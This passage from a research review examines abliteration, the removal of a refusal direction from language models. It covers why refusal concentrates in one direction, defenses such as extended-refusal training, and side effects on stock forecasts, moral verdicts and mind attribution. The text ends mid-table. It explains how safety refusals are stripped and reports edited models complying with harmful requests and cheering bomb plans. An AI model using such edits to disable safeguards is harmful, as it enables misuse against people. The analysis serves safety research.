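Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built the refusal direction mostly from scratch, and contrasts its similarity of 0.155 with the moral subspace's 0.999. But the 0.999 compares two stages of pretraining. The better comparison is the moral subspace's similarity from base model to chat model, which is 0.757. The gap is still large, but some of it may come from measuring at different positions. The moral directions average over the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from the chat marker just before the reply. Post-training gives that marker its role, so it might change most of what the model represents there. Tracking a direction unrelated to refusal at the same marker would show how much of the gap is specific to refusal.

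Activations also vary little along the finished refusal direction. Its variance ranked in the bottom tenth when compared with random directions, while the base model's precursor was at about the 37th percentile. Erasing the finished direction therefore removes little of what the model uses to tell inputs apart, which helps explain why the edit does so little other damage.

### Base models that already refuse

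A base model continues text, so given a transcript in which an assistant receives a harmful request, it may well write a refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests formatted as conversations. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

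In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's refusal direction also worked in the base model. Adding it made the base model refuse more, and erasing it stopped most of its refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that, in these models, chat training strengthened a mechanism that already existed. This seems to contradict the Olmo 3 result.

A direction can affect a model whose own direction is quite different, which partly explains the conflict. Suppose a base model's precursor is (1, 0), the chat model's refusal direction is (0.155, 0.988), and the base model's activation for the payroll clerk's request is (4, 0). Adding 10 units of the chat direction gives (5.55, 9.88), which raises the value along the precursor from 4 to 5.55, perhaps enough to cause a refusal. Erasing the chat direction instead gives about (3.90, −0.61), so the value along the precursor barely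 changes. A similarity of 0.155 could therefore explain why adding a chat direction makes a base model refuse, but it doesn't easily explain why erasing one stops the model from refusing. Since erasing did stop refusals in Qwen and Gemma, their refusal directions probably come more from pretraining than Olmo 3's does.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models from several families, including the same Qwen and Gemma models. A refusal direction from the post-trained model worked in the base model, but one from the base model had only a limited effect in the post-trained model. The direction separating true statements from false ones was similar in both models and worked in either. The natural interpretation is that pretraining supplies some ability to refuse, and that post-training adds much that the base model's direction doesn't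 capture.

These base models may also have been trained on more than ordinary human writing. Web text collected after November 2022 may contain ChatGPT's replies, including its refusals. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the later Qwen2 was trained partly on synthetic text and instruction data. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 12B, trained on an older public dataset, still refused 13% of harmful requests in a check reported in the comments. One commenter suggested that assistants often decline harmful instructions, and another added that a base model would predict fewer scruples in a "henchman".

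The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was the only one pretrained on web data collected before ChatGPT's release, so that data contained no ChatGPT text. Its base version refused about half the harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, and erasing a single direction didn't stop these refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, erasing a direction computed from Vicuna's own activations stopped refusals, but erasing the base model's direction did not. In this family, erasing one direction therefore removed refusal only after chat training. This is consistent with chat training being what makes refusal depend on a single direction, though LLaMA 1 is a weak model and erasure may have failed on it for some other reason.

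### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

They then forced base models to begin their replies with the same kind of phrase. Llama-2's base model normally gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining data contains enough refusals for a base model to continue one that has been started, so post-training can make a model look safe by teaching it only to start refusals.

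Qi and colleagues tested whether developers' training had taken this shortcut by giving chat models and their base versions the same harmful answers and comparing the probabilities each model assigned to each token. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. If a reply had already begun harmfully, the chat models often continued it.

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that neither stage of post-training gives the model much practice at stopping partway through a harmful reply. The example replies people write don't start by helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses in its first words almost never produces a harmful opening, so training doesn't teach it to recover from one. When Qi and colleagues added examples of such recoveries to the training data, the model's safety depended less on the opening.

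Later work supports the claim that the depth of safety behaviour depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version in three models, measuring how much each lowered the probability of unsafe text at every position in a reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version.

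The account needs revising if "shallow" means that the model stops recognising harm after the first few words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal separating harmful from harmless replies gets clearer as a reply goes on. The signal is hard to read from the words the model is writing, but it is clear when researchers insert the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. A model halfway through a harmful answer can therefore still carry information about the harm and keep writing. We would expect this if the gate reading is right, although experimenters can often extract information that a model isn't using.

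### How a repeated opening can produce one direction

Stock openings might also explain why refusal lies so close to a single direction. Labunets (2026) worked out the connection in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* and tested it in OLMo 2 1B, an older and smaller relative of Olmo 3.

During training, each example pushes the model's final activation towards the vector for the correct next token and away from the tokens the model currently expects. For a refusal whose first token is *r*, the push is

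push = *w*ᵣ − (average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities)

where *w*ᵣ is the vector for *r*. If every refusal begins with "I", then every example contributes the same *w*ᵣ, whether the request concerned fraud or malware. Unless the second term differs a great deal between examples, they all push in roughly the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors makes substantial use of. For the first tokens of refusals it has a simple form:

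stable rank = 1 ÷ (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The stable rank of the training targets is 1 if all refusals begin the same way, 2 if one opening accounts for half of them, and 10 if ten openings are equally common. Later steps inside the network can raise or lower the stable rank before it affects what the model learns.

When Labunets fine-tuned the model on synthetic refusals, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the model's activations, and removing one direction stopped fewer refusals. This is fairly direct evidence that the one-direction form of refusal depends on the training examples. But it comes from a single small model, and the directions in which training pushed the activations only partly matched the directions the finished model used for refusal.

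### Training models to explain before they refuse

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the whole refusal. They used another language model to help write long replies to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused, then explained why helping would be wrong. They mixed these with 5,711 ordinary exchanges and fine-tuned three chat models on the combined data. The table compares the original and retrained models before and after weight orthogonalization.

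| Model | Refusals, % | MMLU score | Coherent replies, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, original | 100.0 → 20.7 | 47.5 → 46.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Llama-2 7B, retrained | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 100.0 → 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 → 15.1 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, retrained | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 100.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 → 13.6 | 60.9 → 59.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
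| Qwen2.5 1.5B, retrained | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 100.0 → 96.2 |

The edit that removed most refusals from the original models removed fewer than one in ten from the retrained ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues think training on longer replies spread refusal over many directions and tied it more closely to the model's general abilities. The activation measurements fit the first of these claims. The edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 13.4% in the retrained version, which means less of the retrained model's difference lay along the removed direction.

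The evidence that refusal became tied to general abilities is weaker. The edit lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points in the retrained versions of Llama-2 and the smaller Qwen model, compared with about 1 point in the originals. But the retrained Qwen2.5 3B lost only 0.5 points, less than the original's 1.6. The edit also did slightly less damage to the retrained Llama-2 than to the original on a test of predicting ordinary text.

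The surviving refusals may have other explanations. A retrained model begins with a neutral overview, so whether it refuses may not be determined until partway through the reply. Abu Shairah and colleagues looked for refusal directions only in activations for the prompt, and could have missed a single direction that still controls refusal later in the reply. They also gave the models extra refusal training without checking whether the same number of short refusals would have had a similar effect. Because another language model scored replies as safe or unsafe, a harmless overview that trailed off into nonsense could count as a refusal.

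In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of protecting refusal on eight models against a wider range of attacks. They found that some methods scored well on safety because the model had become evasive or incoherent. Every method except their own did worse overall than no protection on at least one model. They didn't test extended refusals, but they note that the published evidence for that approach comes from only one kind of edit.

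Brugere and colleagues' own method trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the usual refusal direction, while the model keeps refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5 7B produced an average harmfulness score of 0.05 with this training, compared with 0.80 without it. The training barely changed the model's MMLU score. A model can therefore refuse much as before without relying on the direction that ordinary training produces. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks used prompts similar to those in training, and that an attacker who searched for a new direction in the protected model might still find one.

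Together, these experiments make it likely that refusal depends on a single direction because of how developers teach it. Each experiment has gaps, but they changed the training in quite different ways and all made the usual edit less effective. They don't show that refusal is complicated in ordinary chat models, because ordinary training does produce one direction that controls most refusals.

This weakens the inference from removable refusal to modular values. Suppose two developers want their models not to help with theft. One trains a model to answer the payroll clerk with a stock apology, and the other trains a model to discuss embezzlement before declining. If the same edit removes refusal from only the first model, we learn something about the two courses of training, but it would be odd to infer that only the first model had separable values. A defender of the modular-values reading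 could reply that values might also become separable when developers teach them narrowly. That is possible, but it is a claim about what a certain kind of training can do, and someone would have to show it separately for honesty or concern about theft.

### Refusals that depend on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which gives refusal another way to develop. Reblitz-Richardson could turn GPT-OSS 20B's answers into refusals by changing the reasoning that came before them, and the same method turned about half of a small set of refusals into answers. Whether the model would refuse was therefore not yet determined when it finished reading the request. In Llama-3.1 8B, by contrast, refusal seems to be determined before the model writes anything.

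The samples were too small for precise estimates. Seven refusals out of seven is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 65%. The internal evidence is weaker still. As the inserted reasoning made a stronger case that a request was harmless, activations moved along the refusal direction towards compliance, but they moved at least as far along about one in five random directions. The behaviour clearly changed, but this measurement doesn't show that it changed through the refusal direction.

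Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusals that depend on a narrow cue may be easier to reverse than those that draw on broad moral content. The models compared also differ in developer, size and design, so any of those could explain the pattern. A cleaner test would train one base model to refuse both with and without written reasoning.

The GPT-OSS experiments don't establish that refusal after reasoning is closer to a value, even though the model appears to weigh considerations before it decides. The researcher supplied the reasoning, and a sentence stating that a request is harmful could act as a cue for refusal, just as a suspicious word in the request might. If the clerk's request came with reasoning that called her an authorised auditor, a model with a value against theft might reasonably help her, and so might a model that followed the last verdict in its input. The two models would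 respond differently if the verdict in the reasoning plainly contradicted the facts of the request.

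## How behaviour outside refusal changes

We can't predict how a model will behave once it stops refusing just from how it learned to refuse. Suppose a company downloads an edited model and uses it for work that no chat model would refuse, such as comparing suppliers or forecasting sales. If the edit removed only refusals, the company should get the same comparisons and forecasts as from the original model, but if refusal is entangled with the model's other values, they might differ.

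### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of whether removing the refusal direction changes other behaviour uses a task that the original model never refuses. On a questionnaire about drug policy, for example, the original model might decline to give an opinion where the edited model gives one. That difference would only show that the edit had removed refusal, as intended, so it wouldn't be evidence of a side effect.

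Both models also need identical prompts and software, which is hard to arrange with models from the internet. In a pilot, Fafuła compared an original and an edited model compressed with different programs, and the edited one seemed to have lost its low-confidence forecasts. With uncompressed models, the edited Gemma made more low-confidence forecasts than the original. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated chat template, the file that puts markers around messages, and this garbled the instructions. Fafuła found the error by checking token counts, then discarded the whole run and repeated it.

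The random-direction control matters most when a model is choosing between two nearly equal options, because a small disturbance could tip it either way.

### Stock forecasts from edited models

Fafuła used a task from an investment simulator for the Warsaw Stock Exchange. The model plays a research director, reads four analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate, and predicts whether a stock will rise or fall over the coming period. Two original models and their edited versions each made five forecasts for each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. The direction of weekly price movements is close to random, so a consistent difference between two models reading the same briefs reflects their inclinations rather than skill.

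The original models were Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. Both edited versions came from huihui-ai, which maintains the largest public catalogue of abliterated models. No model refused to make any forecast, even at the first attempt.

Besides the forecast, each model stated its confidence, chose a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, and wrote a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision. The table shows how the edited models differed from their originals, with 95% confidence intervals.

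| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
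| Length of confession, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Choice of the one-week horizon, percentage points | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |

Fafuła calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks, because forecasts for the same week share the same market news and aren't independent.

Both edited models were more optimistic than their originals in 16 of the 18 weeks. The market's rise over the period doesn't explain the gap, since the market was the same for each edited model and its original, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. In those weeks, the gap was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

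General damage to the models doesn't explain it well either. Every reply had the required format, and the edit didn't change Qwen's scores on the other checks of instruction-following. Gemma got slightly worse at naming a concrete event that would change its mind, which it did in 95% of replies before the edit and 85% after. None of the models could predict prices. The edited Gemma appeared to make money in rising weeks, but it lost about as much in falling ones.

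After the edit, Gemma's average stated confidence fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, while Qwen's rose by about eleven points. Gemma's drop was very small, though too consistent to be sampling noise. Its forecasts did not become noticeably less consistent to match. The edited Gemma's five forecasts for the same stock and week agreed about as often as the original's, and agreement was between 91% and 95% in all four models.

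### Which predictions Fafuła made in advance

Researchers preregister predictions by publishing them before they collect the data, so that they can't choose them to fit the results. Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and the one that edited models would forecast more rises held in both model families.

Fafuła also predicted that edited models would make fewer forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.45 or less. The prediction failed, as hardly any model ever stated a confidence that low. Gemma made no such forecasts before or after the edit, and Qwen's share fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The share of Gemma's forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of what the prediction implied. Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data and so treats the result as exploratory.

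The remaining prediction was that edited models would express less doubt in their confessions. The plan was to fix a list of doubt words before the run, but Fafuła wrote the list afterwards, so this result is exploratory too. The result depended on which words were counted. Both edited models used fewer words for risk and uncertainty but more concessions. When Fafuła counted both kinds together, measured doubt went up in Gemma and down in Qwen.

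### What the forecasts say about refusal

Fafuła argues that the edited models weren't just speaking more freely. The original models had refused nothing, so they had no suppressed answers, and freer speech should have raised confidence in both families, but Gemma's fell. Neither argument is conclusive. A model can hedge without refusing, and activity along the refusal direction might make a forecast more cautious even when it is far too weak to cause a refusal. Gemma's fall in confidence is also too small to be strong evidence.

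A forecast of a rise may simply be the more agreeable answer. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from Qwen2, the model leaned towards answering "Certainly" instead of "No", and a similar bias could favour "bull" over "bear". Fafuła acknowledges that the shift may be a general positivity unrelated to finance. Asking whether the fund should sell each stock would help to separate agreeableness from optimism, because agreeing would then be the pessimistic answer.

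Fafuła reports no random-direction control, and the 21,600 forecasts don't make up for that. They measure very precisely how two edited models differ from their originals, but they cover only two edits. If an arbitrary edit were equally likely to raise or lower the number of optimistic forecasts, two such edits would shift it in the same direction half the time.

It's also unclear exactly what huihui-ai did to the models, because its procedure isn't fully public. It may have changed more than one direction, or treated the two families differently, which could explain why confidence moved in opposite ways. Every forecast also used the same task, role and language (Polish).

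There is good evidence that these edited models are "a different decision-maker", but weaker evidence that losing refusal made them different. A company using one should care about the difference whatever the cause.

### Moral verdicts after the edit

In a test of moral judgment, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the weights of one layer in each of three models, and also ran random edits. The models judged 48 scenarios before and after the removal, choosing from a fixed set of answers.

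| Model | Refusals, % | Accuracy of moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 → 0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90 → 47.5 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

Removing the refusal direction reduced Llama's correct verdicts from 36 to 29. Random edits of the same size left its accuracy at 0.747 on average, with a spread of 0.007, and random edits twice that size lowered it to 0.74. Removing a direction associated with the assistant's style of speech left it at 0.75. The loss is therefore specific to the refusal direction, not a general effect of removing a meaningful direction.

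Reblitz-Richardson also tried the edit at half strength. Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests, as before, but its accuracy fell by 0.083, or four verdicts (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17). This is hard to explain if the direction carries only a late switch between answering and declining. Weakening such a switch might have no effect until it fails, but it shouldn't make the model worse at judging scenarios when the task doesn't involve refusing.

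Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content, so a direction computed from them includes some of that content. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether someone could remove Llama's refusals without the loss. This edit left more than half of the refusals in place, so the direction may have been a poor match for whatever controls refusal in Llama, as it was in the invented gate network. Repeating the 48 scenarios with the many-layer edit that Arditi and colleagues used, or with directions chosen for few side effects, would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

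Of the other two models, Olmo 3 gained two correct verdicts and Qwen lost three. Reblitz-Richardson reports that both changes fall within the range produced by random edits, but gives that range only for Llama. If Qwen's range were as narrow as Llama's, a loss of three verdicts would fall outside it.

The paper also gives Olmo 3's accuracy after the edit as 0.73, which seems to contradict the 0.79. It reports the lower figure with a test in which refusals fell from 25% to zero, and the higher figure with one in which they fell from 57.5% to zero. Reblitz-Richardson explains that the starting refusal rates differ because the tests used different requests and software, but doesn't explain the two accuracy figures. They most likely come from separate runs, with 35 correct verdicts in one and 38 in the other, both close to the original 36.

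In a further test of Olmo 3 on 120 questions, erasing the direction from the activations at one layer changed accuracy from 0.742 to 0.750, within the range that five random directions produced (0.733 to 0.750). This version of the edit didn't stop the model refusing, so the result is little evidence about a model that no longer refuses.

Correct verdicts are evidence of moral knowledge, not of values, so the Olmo 3 and Qwen results fit both the gate reading and the modular-values reading. Llama's result fits neither very well. Under the modular-values reading, ablation removes only a concern about wrongdoing, so the model should still be able to tell right from wrong.

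### A broader set of side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of editing activations on Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 18 datasets. Edits that suppressed refusal often lowered the models' scores on short everyday moral dilemmas, by 26% in the worst case. This is further evidence that suppressing refusal can change a model's moral verdicts.

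Their standard setup discards any edit that changes the model's predictions on harmless instructions by more than a set amount, similar to the filter in the original ablation work. An edit could pass this filter and still affect the model's moral verdicts, because ordinary instructions rarely call for them.

Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects of an edit in one number, which they call entanglement:

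entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all the other tests)

If an edit changes scores on three other tests by 0.02, −0.02 and −0.26, the squares of those changes are 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0676. Their average is 0.0228, and the entanglement is the square root of that, about 0.15. This score shows that behaviour changed a good deal, but not which behaviour or whether it got better or worse. Either shared machinery or an imprecise edit could produce it. Siu and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about the mechanism.

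The benchmark also measures sycophancy, meaning uncritical agreement with the user, and "sneaking", where a model asked to rephrase the user's opinion quietly changes it. Social behaviours, the group that includes sycophancy, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. But that figure is the worst case across edits aimed at refusal, hallucination and bias, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusal.

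*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* tests whether changing a model's sycophancy also changes its refusals. The experiment made models more or less sycophantic by intervening on their activations during training. With the intervention removed, the trained models then answered 400 prompts that tested sycophancy and 296 harmful requests. Sycophancy changed substantially in both directions, but refusals didn't consistently change with it. If one disposition produced both refusal and resistance to sycophancy, the two should have changed together. Removing refusal could still make a model more sycophantic, even if making it more sycophantic doesn't affect refusal.

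### What edited models say about minds and beliefs

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed survey of an edited model's stated beliefs. The researchers erased the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds. They also had answers from 500 people in the United States to most of the same questions.

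| Attribution of mind to | Original models | Edited models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | Not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | Not reported |

Every increase except the one for humans was statistically significant. The edited models also expressed slightly more belief in God (4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale) and in ghosts, spirits and the like (1.20 to 1.63 on a scale that the main text gives as 0 to 3). Their scores on exam questions and on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts didn't change significantly.

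Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses a broad tendency to see minds in things, and that erasing the refusal direction restores it. But an edited chat model still has the rest of its post-training, so it isn't the same as a model that never had safety training.

The questions about the model's own mind are also a doubtful test of side effects. Developers train chat models to deny being conscious, and such a denial resembles a refusal. One of the refusal directions Joad and colleagues computed produced answers stressing that the model isn't human. If the ordinary refusal direction covers such disclaimers, the edit would remove them along with refusals, as someone who accepts the gate reading might expect. An effect on a model's answers about the minds of cheetahs is harder to explain with a gate.

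The edited models might also just rate everything higher. Kim and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they measured angles between directions in Llama's activations. The average angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds to things was 100 degrees in the base model and 110 degrees in the chat model. For questions about the same things' physical qualities, such as durability, the angle did not change significantly. Asking the edited models how durable a robot is would show whether they rate everything higher.

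Kim and colleagues also used 95 questions on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They compared the models' probabilities for each answer with the proportions of people who chose it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the share of people who gave an answer, *q* is the model's probability for that answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. A divergence of zero means the two match exactly. Erasing the refusal direction reduced the divergence by 0.314 on average, so the edited models' answers were closer to the public's.

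An edit could bring a model's answers closer to human opinion just by making the model less certain, without giving it human values. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question and the model gives "yes" a probability of 1%. The divergence is about 2.09. If an edit raises that probability to 10%, the divergence falls to 0.75, even though the model still says no nine times out of ten. This explanation fits some of the published examples but not others. On life after death, where −1 is a firm no and +1 a firm yes, the models moved from −0.73 to −0.07, which is close to having no opinion. On belief in God, they moved away from neutral, from +0.03 to +0.33.

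The same team tested the same three models in an earlier paper, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). The increases for animals, chatbots and technology were similar in both papers, but the estimated increase in belief in God was 2.94 in the earlier paper and 0.23 in the later one. The two papers may have scored the question differently. If they didn't, the size of this effect depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

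Refusal may also affect whether models report on their own internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies tests in which researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an "injected thought". The paper reports that introspection and refusal are in tension in many current models. It cites a separate experiment in which training models to detect such vectors weakened their refusals.

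These experiments are good evidence that removing a refusal direction can change more than a model's refusals. It is less clear whether they show a change in values. Survey answers are only what a model says about itself or the world, and a model that rates animals' minds more highly might treat animals no differently when it plans a farm. Kim and colleagues say that further research is needed to show how such answers affect decisions.

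### Are edited models "sociopaths"?

The hosting site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026. These are counts of published versions, not of people using them.

In 2026 the company Abliteration.ai began selling access to uncensored language models, partly for security testing. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

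The prediction could be right even if the comparison to a sociopath is wrong, because a model that helps everyone will help people with bad intentions. The comparison is a claim about the model's character. In the everyday sense, a sociopath knows that an act will hurt someone, doesn't care, and will hurt people for his own ends without being asked.

Edited models often seem to recognise harm and help anyway, though the gate and modular-values readings differ on whether the models ever cared about it. None of the experiments described here found an edited model pursuing harm on its own initiative, but they do show edited models complying more readily. Reblitz-Richardson gave models borderline requests along with instructions to adopt various personas, and the edit raised compliance from 75% to 100% in Olmo 3, from 90% to 100% in Qwen and from 70% to 95% in Llama. After the edit, the assigned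 persona made almost no difference to whether Olmo 3 helped.

If the payroll clerk asks an edited model for help embezzling, it will probably help her. A malicious model would also do harm nobody had asked for, such as suggesting embezzlement to a colleague who had only asked about overtime, or sabotaging the auditor's spreadsheet. The edited Llama also gets more questions about right and wrong incorrect, but this looks like a loss of moral knowledge rather than malice, since a sociopath is supposed to know right from wrong.

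The evidence better supports the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which denies that abliteration is "a clean excision". It suggests that edited models may behave differently because they lose performance, but there is stronger evidence that their inclinations and judgments can change even when their exam scores don't.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some edited models have a "bubbly persona" and call building a bomb a great idea. This goes beyond compliance, since encouragement might push a hesitant person to act. The encouragement doesn't have to come from malice, because chat models are often enthusiastic about users' plans, and one that no longer treats bombs as a special case may respond to a plan to build one in the same way. Hunter worries most about people with nobody else to talk to, for whom that enthusiasm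 could be dangerous.

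## Experiments on other value-related directions

The edits described so far all target refusal. If a model's values are separate parts, researchers should be able to find a direction for a value itself and change that value about as cleanly as they can stop refusals. Experiments on moral judgment, political censorship and general misconduct come closer to testing this, and their results are messier than the refusal result.

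### Moral, grammatical and economic goodness

People can call an action, a sentence or a watch "good" without confusing the three meanings. To test whether language models also separate these meanings, Cho and colleagues wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very virtuous, then made four versions of each with more and more grammatical mistakes. In another set of sentences, they varied the price of an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's watch. People easily separated the meanings, and their ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only .05.

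Many models had trouble judging grammar separately from morality. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a faultless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that contained a small mistake but described paying for clean water in drought-stricken villages.

The table shows how closely 11 models' grammar and price ratings tracked morality, and how closely they tracked the quality they were meant to measure. A model that kept the qualities separate would score near 0 in the morality columns and near 1 in the others.

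| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .70 | .46 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .37 | .84 | .57 | .56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .37 | .48 | .42 | .29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .40 | .80 | .14 | .81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
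| Mistral Small 24B | .13 | .92 | .24 | .68 |
| Qwen3 32B | .04 | .95 | .34 | .54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .09 | .96 | .05 | .89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .09 | .96 | −.01 | .96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |

(The paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether the morality figures for price ratings use people's moral ratings or the model's own. The two agree so closely that it hardly matters.)

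Morality affects the models' judgments of grammar and price, but their moral ratings barely depend on either. Model size doesn't explain this confusion, since the number of parameters had almost no correlation with its degree. The rarity of immoral and ungrammatical sentences in ordinary text doesn't explain it either. When Cho and colleagues chose sentences that were equally predictable to Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammar, the correlation between its moral and grammar ratings was still .40. Base models showed the same overlap in their activations as chat models, so post-training isn't needed to produce it.

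### Why the moral edit had to be doubled

To get a moral direction, Cho and colleagues subtracted the average activation for 48 sentences about terrible acts from the average for 48 sentences about admirable ones. Erasing this direction did not reliably change the models' moral ratings, so they doubled the edit:

*x′* = *x* − 2*r*(*r*·*x*)

Doubling the edit reverses the part of the activation along the direction instead of removing it. In the earlier invented example, the clerk's vector (2, 1, 3) extended 2 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The doubled edit turns it into (−0.4, −2.2, 3), which extends −2 units. If the direction encodes goodness, an admirable act now registers as bad along it, to the same degree that it previously registered as good.

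These experiments didn't remove moral judgment in the way that Arditi and colleagues removed refusal. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Cho and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and later layers may have restored what the edit removed.

Even the doubled edit, applied in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, only lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings from .92 to .68. If the direction carried all of the model's moral information, reversing it should have made the correlation strongly negative. Either the model also represents morality along other directions, or later layers undid much of the edit's effect.

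Meanwhile, the model got better at the other two tasks. Its grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Its ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the sizes of animals, didn't change in any consistent way. Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information had been interfering with the other judgments.

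A complete reversal wouldn't have produced this improvement. Suppose a model's grammar rating is the true grammar score plus 0.4 times the morality score. Reversing the whole moral contribution would change the 0.4 to −0.4, which would make the rating just as inaccurate. But if only half of the contribution lay along the edited direction, the edit would change that half from +0.2 to −0.2, cancelling the remaining +0.2. The improvement is another hint that one direction carries only part of the model's moral information.

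These ratings measure moral knowledge, so they don't show directly whether values are modular. They do show that an edit aimed at morality can change judgments unrelated to it, roughly as the entangled reading predicts for dispositions. But the model judged grammar better after the edit, so moral and grammatical judgment aren't one mechanism.

### Erasing political censorship

Frank tried to remove a tendency that some developers deliberately build in, which is to avoid or distort topics that the Chinese government censors. Frank computed a political direction from sensitive questions and matched controls, then ablated it in four models. Frank reports that three of them (GLM-4 9B, Phi-4-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) then gave accurate answers, while Qwen3 8B made things up.

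The claim about the three accurate models is weaker than it sounds. People classified 32 of their answers with and without the edit:

| Kind of answer | Without the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 |

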